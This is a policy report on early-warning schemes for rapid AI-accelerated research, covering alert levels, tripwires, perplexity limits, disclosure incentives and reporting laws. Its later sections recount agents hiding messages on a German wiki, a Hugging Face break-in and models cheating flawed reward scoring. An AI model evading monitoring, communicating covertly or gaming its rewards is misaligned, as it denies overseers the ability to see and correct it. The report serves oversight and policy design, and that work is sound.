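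The replacement had one alert for credible threats and another for credible threats that were also specific and impending. Each alert was supposed to describe the threat, advise people what to do and carry an expiry date. This fixed the colour scale's worst faults, but officials issued neither alert in more than four years because they never had intelligence specific enough to meet the standard. In December 2015 they added a bulletin for more general dangers.

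A takeoff warning could fail in either of these ways. Companies and officials could leave it permanently at a middle level that requires no action, since AI research is nearly always speeding up somewhere. Or they could demand evidence so specific that they would get it only after a disaster.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States has over a thousand tornadoes in a typical year, so forecasters can count how often their warnings were right and adjust. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for AI takeoff warnings, because no takeoff has ever happened. Nuclear engineers have a problem more like that of AI researchers, since reactor cores have rarely melted. But the engineers know how often pumps and power supplies fail, and can work out how a series of failures would end. They know, for example, that fuel will overheat if a reactor loses cooling, whereas AI researchers don't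 know whether a company's research would keep speeding up, level off or slow down after AI doubled its pace.

AI also differs from these fields in who can take the measurements. The Weather Service owns its radars, so it doesn't have to rely on a company with a financial interest in the result. Nuclear warnings do depend partly on the company, which owns the plant's instruments and employs the person who declares the emergency. But the NRC also receives data directly and has inspectors at the plant, and anyone with a radiation detector can take a reading outside the fence. Nobody can measure from outside an AI company how much of the research its models are doing.

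Pandemics are the closest match to AI. A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and trade, and China concealed the scale of SARS in early 2003. Under the amended rules, if a country turns down WHO's help in assessing an outbreak, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. The earlier wording was "may". This works because travellers carry the disease abroad, where foreign doctors can find it. An AI company's internal research leaves far fewer traces, so the company's own data, and outsiders' access to them, matter much more.

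A warning about AI would also be harder to judge afterwards than a tornado warning. A forecast doesn't affect whether a tornado arrives, so anyone can check whether it was right. If companies slow down after an AI warning and no takeoff follows, the slowdown may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Companies that lost money would have an incentive to believe there was no danger, and the next warning could meet more resistance even if the first had been right.

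AI warning schemes should not copy the nuclear rule that two Alert triggers at the same plant still make only an Alert. The rule keeps the decision fast and simple, but evidence of a takeoff will probably come as several ambiguous signs, which should count together. Suppose the chance of a takeoff is 20% and two independent signs appear, each twice as likely in a takeoff as without one. The first raises the probability to 33% and the second to 50%. A scheme that ignored the second sign could leave a government below its threshold for acting when it should be above it.

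### What AI could borrow

Companies and governments can still agree on trigger levels before they need them, as several proposals for AI now suggest. Agreement is easier while nobody knows which company will reach a trigger first, and it spares officials from having to invent a response in an afternoon, as they did over Fable. A useful trigger has to be something people can measure in the time available, which rules out "AI has started a takeoff." An outside evaluator's finding that the pace has doubled and that AI caused most of the increase might qualify, if the evaluator were already working inside the company.

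The levels should also rate the chance of a takeoff separately from the harm it might do, as the Weather Service does with its watches and advisories. Rapid progress calls for a different response if the models are deceptive than if they are well-behaved. In 2009, WHO's pandemic scale measured how far the virus had spread, but governments assumed that it measured severity too.

The nuclear classes also show how actors can use the same alert level even when they need different amounts of evidence to act. At a Site Area Emergency, the plant tries to save the reactor, evacuation staff go to their posts, and most residents stay where they are. In the earlier invented example, a 20% chance of a takeoff justified an effective short delay but not a national shutdown. At an alert level that meant roughly 20%, a company would therefore delay its next training run, while the government would ask for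 data and prepare an order without issuing it. Researchers could use the same announcement to decide whether to change projects. A single trigger would be too early for some of these actors only if it required them all to take the same action.

Rules for standing down may be the hardest to adapt. A forecaster can watch a storm dissolve on radar, but if a company pauses its research, its measured acceleration will fall because of the pause, so the drop would not show that it was safe to resume. The company should have to show that it has, for example, fixed the fault in its model or found that the original measurement was wrong. Restrictions on AI research also need an expiry date, or they could last for years, as the orange alert at American airports did.

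## Graded limits and alert levels for AI

AI companies already use a simple trigger agreed in advance, the if-then commitment. The company promises to delay developing or releasing a model that has a certain dangerous capability unless certain protections are in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, called these capabilities tripwires and proposed six. Five concerned weapons, hacking and persuasion, and the sixth was the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

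Karnofsky thought a tripwire was worth having only if the danger was large and the protections were hard to put in place. He thought companies should adopt quick and cheap protections as soon as a risk seemed even somewhat plausible. Slower or more expensive protections should prevent enough expected damage to outweigh their expense and the harm from delaying useful AI. The company is again comparing B and C, but before the emergency.

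A model that can't answer questions about biological weapons can't help anyone build one, but passing such an easy test doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If it succeeds, no practical test is left to show that it is safe, and the company should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

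A limit eval for AI research is hard to design because the most realistic test is the company's own research. A company might have to let a model automate the work to learn that it can. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in METR's tests of public models that easier tests are also becoming less useful.

### Who should set the thresholds

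Companies wrote most of the early tripwires themselves, without explaining how they had chosen them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project involving the OECD and Oxford, asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 how to set thresholds. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as examining a model more closely, adding protections or pausing development.

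The respondents disagreed about where the thresholds should be, how to justify a particular level, how many levels there should be, and how much weight to give the computing power used in training. Most thought that a company should announce publicly when it had crossed a threshold, but they disagreed about what it should do next. The questionnaire may have made thresholds look more popular than they are, because it had no direct question about whether they were a good idea.

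### Minimum measures when AI develops AI

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds specifically for AI research, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The team included researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, so the proposal has some support in China as well as the West.

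A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and what makes them safe. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

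Anthropic has probably passed this point. Cotra estimates that AI has increased the company's research labour tenfold. If so, losing the agents would remove nine tenths of that labour, while the layoffs would remove about half. This simple comparison would give the same result for any gain above about twofold, but it may understate how hard experienced researchers are to replace.

The second threshold is about speed. It is met when AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By the time the threshold is met, the company should be promptly telling its home government about any catastrophic risk that emerges from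 AI-accelerated research, even if it uses the model only internally. It should also be able to stop well-funded hackers, its own employees and its AI systems from stealing critical software.

Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began when the paper came out would still be preparing in December 2026. The trigger for preparing therefore has to come long before the threshold, when a takeoff still looks fairly unlikely.

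### OpenAI's evolving limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

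This would put the burden of proof on developers. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until somebody fills in those details, a company can support the proposal without giving anything up.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so it is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

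Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a shared measure a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants a first limit that developers won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

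Developers may not have long to choose that limit. At the pace of 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

A perplexity limit is attractive because it would apply whatever was causing the speedup, and even METR couldn't establish the cause for certain from inside Anthropic.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on December 4 but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index.

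A model with higher loss can be more capable. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, gives figures from Kaplan's post in which GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can game the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that can never output the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite as soon as a Z appeared in the test, so the company would seem to be nowhere near the limit. A company could also game the number more subtly. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 0.69.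 If the company trains it to give one useless token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, the loss rises to 0.82, but the model is hardly any less useful. That increase is about twice the difference between 0.76 and 0.70.

A company could also change its model's perplexity without meaning to cheat. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 16. If the company's software splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, though the model predicts the word equally well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to a fixed limit. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every company's models on the same text and averaging over characters instead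 of tokens. Deliberate gaming would be much harder to catch, and the evaluator would probably have to inspect the training data and methods.

The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they couldn't improve pretraining. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so a flaw in the scoring can teach it to cheat. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable AI without breaking the limit.

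Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit barred them from using. If somebody stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and developers could add other limits later. That seems right as long as companies don't treat the first limit as a substitute for the others. Pachocki himself suggested basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements". His proposal is therefore compatible with Kaplan's, which is to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

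A cap on computing power, which the AI Futures Project prefers, requires someone to decide which work counts as making models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather have the definition include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI. That choice makes sense only if missing a takeoff is worse than holding up useful research.

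### An illustrative four-level scale

The scale below is an illustration with invented triggers. It combines three indicators:

- **Capability:** the company's score on a broad capability index has risen at least twice as fast as before for six months.
- **Prediction:** its pretraining loss on a shared text has fallen at least twice as fast as before for six months.
- **Automation:** AI completes at least half of its research and development with only high-level supervision. (Anthropic's figure was 26% in August 2026.)

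| Level | Evidence | Developers | Governments | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No indicator has reached its trigger | Publish all three figures every quarter and practise a pause | Collect the figures and prepare legal powers | Continue current projects |
| 2 | One has | Give embedded evaluators the underlying data | Request data from other developers and draft an order | Raise concerns internally and plan who could change projects |
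| 3 | Two have | Delay the next large training run and wait 60 days before using new models for capabilities research | Order rivals to do the same | Move to urgent safety work, starting with those who would lose the least expertise |
| 4 | All three have, and evaluators have ruled out ordinary causes | Stop capabilities research | Order a 90-day halt for every company, renewable only on new evidence | Help check the halt, and warn the public if anyone conceals a violation |

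The US government would need a new law to issue the orders at Levels 3 and 4, because acceleration alone doesn't meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of an emergency.

The levels rate only the chance of a takeoff. If a company's best model fails its alignment tests, everyone should take the actions for the next level up.

### When the indicators disagree

Suppose a company's loss is falling seven times as fast as before, as OpenAI's did in 2026, but its capability score is rising only 1.4 times as fast as before and AI completes 30% of its research. The company is at Level 2 because only the prediction indicator, which is based on loss, has reached its trigger.

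To see whether that is the right response, suppose that each indicator has an 80% chance of reaching its trigger in a takeoff and a 20% chance otherwise, independently of the others. If the chance of a takeoff was 20% beforehand, it is now about 6%, because the two indicators that have not reached their triggers outweigh the one that has. A short delay that requires a 10% chance would be a mistake, but a request for data does so little harm that a 6% chance is enough to justify it.

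With two alarms, the chance would be 50%, and with three it would be 94%. In the earlier example, where a government could delay training instead of shutting it down, an immediate shutdown required a chance of about 93%, so three alarms would be just enough to justify one.

A rule that required the same number of alarms for every action would do badly:

| Alarms required | False alarm rate without a takeoff | Missed alarm rate in a takeoff |
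| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 49% | 1% |
| At least two | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 1% | 49% |

It would be reasonable to request data after one alarm, but a rule that halted the industry after one would do so far too often. Requiring all three would make mistaken halts rare, but companies that waited for all three before even a short delay would miss about half of all takeoffs.

These figures are too optimistic, because one ordinary cause can set off several indicators at once. For example, a company might finish a huge data centre and use it to train better models that also do more of its research. Suppose ordinary causes like this set off all three indicators in 10% of cases where no takeoff is happening. The false alarm rate for the strictest rule then rises from 1% to 11%, and the chance of a takeoff given three alarms falls from 94% to 54%. A 54% chance would still justify a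 delay but not an immediate shutdown, so Level 4 also requires evaluators to rule out ordinary causes.

Missing figures are a bigger problem. If the company in the example didn't publish its automation figure, the alarm from its loss and the lack of one from its capability score would cancel out, and the chance of a takeoff would stay at 20%. If it published only its loss, the chance would be 50%. In both cases there would be only one alarm, so a simple count would leave the company at Level 2, although a short delay would be justified. A company could therefore avoid a delay by withholding its figures.

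A missing figure should count as an alarm, but it should not raise the alert above Level 3. Otherwise one company could halt the whole industry by publishing nothing.

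## Getting evidence from companies to those who can act

Treating a missing figure as a warning sign gives companies a reason to publish, but if they still don't publish, officials have to act without the evidence. Companies have the best evidence of a takeoff, but they usually gain by continuing their research. Governments can order a halt but see little of what happens inside a company. Researchers may know a great deal, but they can't order a halt, and their contracts usually forbid them from telling outsiders what they have seen.

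This gap does harm when the full evidence would change what a government should do. In an earlier example, an official who read only a company's summary failed to act when the full measurements would have justified acting. Secrecy can also cause false alarms. For example, if the official's threshold had been 20% instead of 30%, the summary would have been enough to act on, even if the full measurements showed only an ordinary speedup.

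### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a company will publish what it knows without being forced to. Suppose a company measures the pace of its research, and the result is equally likely to be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 times the normal pace. The company can stay silent but can't lie, and it wants an official to believe the pace is as low as possible.

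If the official took silence to mean the average, 2, a company at 1 or 1.5 would publish its result. Silence would then mean 2, 2.5 or 3, with an average of 2.5, so a company at 2 would publish as well. That would raise the average among silent companies to 2.75, and a company at 2.5 would publish too. Only a company at 3 gains nothing by publishing, so the official can read silence as a tripling. Economists call this process unravelling.

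Voluntary disclosure often stops before every company has disclosed. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressings printed the fat content on the bottle, while many makers of fattier ones didn't. The economist Alan Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell once every bottle had a label, which suggests that shoppers hadn't taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

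Unravelling also requires the official to know that the company has the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company never measured its pace. If a company whose pace is 2.5 or 3 stays silent, the official can't distinguish it from one that has no figures, and the official's best estimate is only about 2.2. A legal duty to measure would therefore make silence more informative, even if companies didn't have to publish the results.

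Publishing must also do the company little harm. Suppose it hurts the company as much as a rise of 0.6 in the official's estimate would. Companies at 1 and 1.5 still publish, but a company at 2 doesn't, because publishing would lower the official's estimate by only 0.5. The official can no longer tell a doubling from a tripling.

In most industries that harm falls on the company alone, but evidence of acceleration may also help rivals accelerate. Rivals could copy the methods from a description, and even a bare figure might lead a rival to move more computing power into automated research. Full publication could therefore help bring about the takeoff that officials want to detect. The danger is much smaller if a few trusted people see the methods and everyone else sees only the pace. Anthropic has published the share of its research that AI completes, and OpenAI has published its pretraining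 losses, so both companies seem to think such totals reveal little.

Finally, a company's silence is informative only if everyone agrees on which news is bad. A company selling shares may want investors to think its research is speeding up and regulators to think it isn't, so its silence could mean either. Even an official who interprets the silence correctly may be unable to use it to justify an emergency order, because a judge reviewing the order would expect facts about the model.

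### What each channel carries

Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. The table compares those laws with the main alternatives. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Channel | What it reveals | Who receives it | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 summaries | The company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
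| SB 53 incident reports | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same office | Within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act incident reports | Stolen weights, loss of control and some kinds of deception, even if nobody is hurt | The Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask | Within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Whether the company's safeguards are adequate | The Commerce Department and the company | At least every six months, and within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
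| Embedded evaluators | Whatever their agreement lets them report | Whomever the agreement names | Possibly within days |
| White House accord auditors | Whether the company's safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | No deadline |

Only the first two of these channels are legal duties today. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models. The company decides what to assess, and the law doesn't require it to measure the speed of its research. If that speed doubled the day after a quarterly summary, the state might not learn of it for three months.

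The summaries may also stay within the Office of Emergency Services. They are exempt from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The law expressly lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The law also doesn't give the office any power to stop a model.

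The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would improve on this by requiring every frontier developer, whatever its size, to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. Companies could still redact the documents they publish, but they would also have to send the Commerce Department a complete copy. SB 53 only requires them to keep the redacted material for five years. But faster research isn't an incident under either the bill or SB 53, so neither deadline would apply to it.

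The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours begin only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which could take as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Acceleration alone also wouldn't meet the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk.

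The referral duty would apply only at companies that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $3 billion, because it kept its best models for its own research, would need no verifier. Yet a takeoff could happen there without outsiders noticing. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies above both limits would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first one. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and everyone used all the time allowed, the first verifiers would not start work until mid-2028.

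Embedded evaluators could start much sooner. Amodei wants each frontier developer to give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. A team that already knew the company's data could probably judge a sudden speedup in much less than eleven weeks.

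Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors act for the government and have a legal right to see the bank's records, while an evaluator such as METR has only the access the company grants. If the company can also redact the findings, as Anthropic did with METR's, an embedded evaluator could know that the company had reached a trigger and be unable to tell anyone with the power to respond. The agreement should name officials whom the evaluator may tell, without the company's approval, whether the company has reached the trigger.

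Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their executives signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

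The accord had no dates until December 3. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed that day to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by the same date. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

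These auditors could still be useful, because a board will find it harder to approve the next training run after an outsider tells it that the company's controls don't work. But the accord doesn't require them to measure how much AI speeds up research, and it gives no government agency a legal right to their findings. It is a weaker way of getting evidence to officials than California's quarterly summaries.

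### The wiki that nobody reported

An incident in 2026 shows how long outsiders can wait for evidence from companies. That spring, OpenAI's AI agents began using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers, as a message board. The dates in May, June and July come from a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 24 | The agents start posting |
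| June 2 | A moderator of the site notices the posts and cleans them up |
| June 16 to 22 | The agents make about 13,000 edits, then stop |
| July 1 to 2 | The agents make a last burst of edits |
| Late August | Independent researchers find the posts |
| September 4 | Reuters publishes the story, and OpenAI later confirms it |
| September 7 | The European Commission confirms that it has received a report from OpenAI |

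The public therefore learned of the incident 103 days after it began. The Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter), cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Somebody at the company may have known for longer. The edits stopped on June 22, 74 days before the story appeared, and Willison presumes that this was because OpenAI shut the agents down. The researchers also found that visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site before the activity stopped, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known "many months before", but that overstates it, since the first posts were less than four months old.

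OpenAI didn't say when it found out, and it denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. The second point is fair, because no American law required a report. SB 53 would not normally cover a loss of control that injured nobody. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

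Deadlines could have shortened the delay considerably. If OpenAI knew by June 22 and the incident counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have had to report it by June 25. The EU's AI Act allows 15 days for most serious incidents, which would have meant July 7. The European Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI's report arrived, so the public can't tell whether the company met that deadline. European officials may have known about the incident while American officials were still asking about it.

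The delay may also have weakened an investigation. In August, METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in, but Moody notes that their review focused on one week in July and left out earlier incidents. The Next Web observes that if OpenAI already knew about the wiki, its investigators had a precedent, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether they used it.

Outsiders had an unusually good chance of catching this incident because the agents had left thousands of messages on the open web. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers began finding other sites within hours of the first story, and Reuters later reported at least ten more. Faster research inside a company would leave no such public messages. If a company had doubled its pace of research and kept the speedup secret for 103 days, it would have made nearly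 seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

### Can outsiders stay independent?

The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that evaluators want to stay "in the company's good graces" because the company can end their access at any time. METR names five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that have given it access. For the Hugging Face review, OpenAI set the terms and allowed the investigators only a few days at its offices. An evaluator in that position may be too lenient without lying, for example by not asking for a document that the company would not want to hand over.

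The FRONTIER Act has some good defences against this. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence from the industry, or if it approved models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards and hadn't warned of the problem. The verifier would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, and would have to describe any limits on its access. But the company would still choose its own verifier, and a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies.

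Legal powers don't fully solve the problem either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks they worked in. AI evaluators who spend years at one company could likewise come to see its risks as its managers do. They should therefore move between companies, and a second team should sometimes repeat their work.

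Krueger would go further and send in dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they need. They would be harder for the company to co-opt, but each could leak the company's methods or have them stolen, which might speed up the whole industry. The most sensitive material should therefore stay in the company's offices. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require this during their annual compliance audits and restrict note-taking and copying.

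Protecting trade secrets justifies keeping methods from the public, but not keeping the pace of research from officials, who can decide on a delay without knowing how to train a model. The cause of a speedup is harder to explain without revealing the methods, because the best evidence that AI is responsible may be a description of what the AI did. Officials would have to rely on the evaluators' judgement about the cause, which is another reason to want two teams.

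### Reports that nobody has to act on

Even if a report reaches the right official, it may not lead to action. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it gets from developers, and the FRONTIER Act would impose the same duty on a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but neither text requires the reviewer to decide anything. Under the Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, so a sceptical Secretary could choose an equally sceptical reviewer. The bill also authorises hardly any money for the new office, which might struggle to understand the reports, let alone respond to them.

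An unread report could make matters worse, because the company could continue its research and say truthfully that it had told the government. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within, say, ten days, by issuing an order, asking for specific further evidence, or explaining why neither was necessary. The Secretary would also have to send a copy of the answer to the relevant committees of Congress. A Secretary who thought the evidence too weak could still decline to act, but would have to say so while there was still time for somebody to challenge that judgement.
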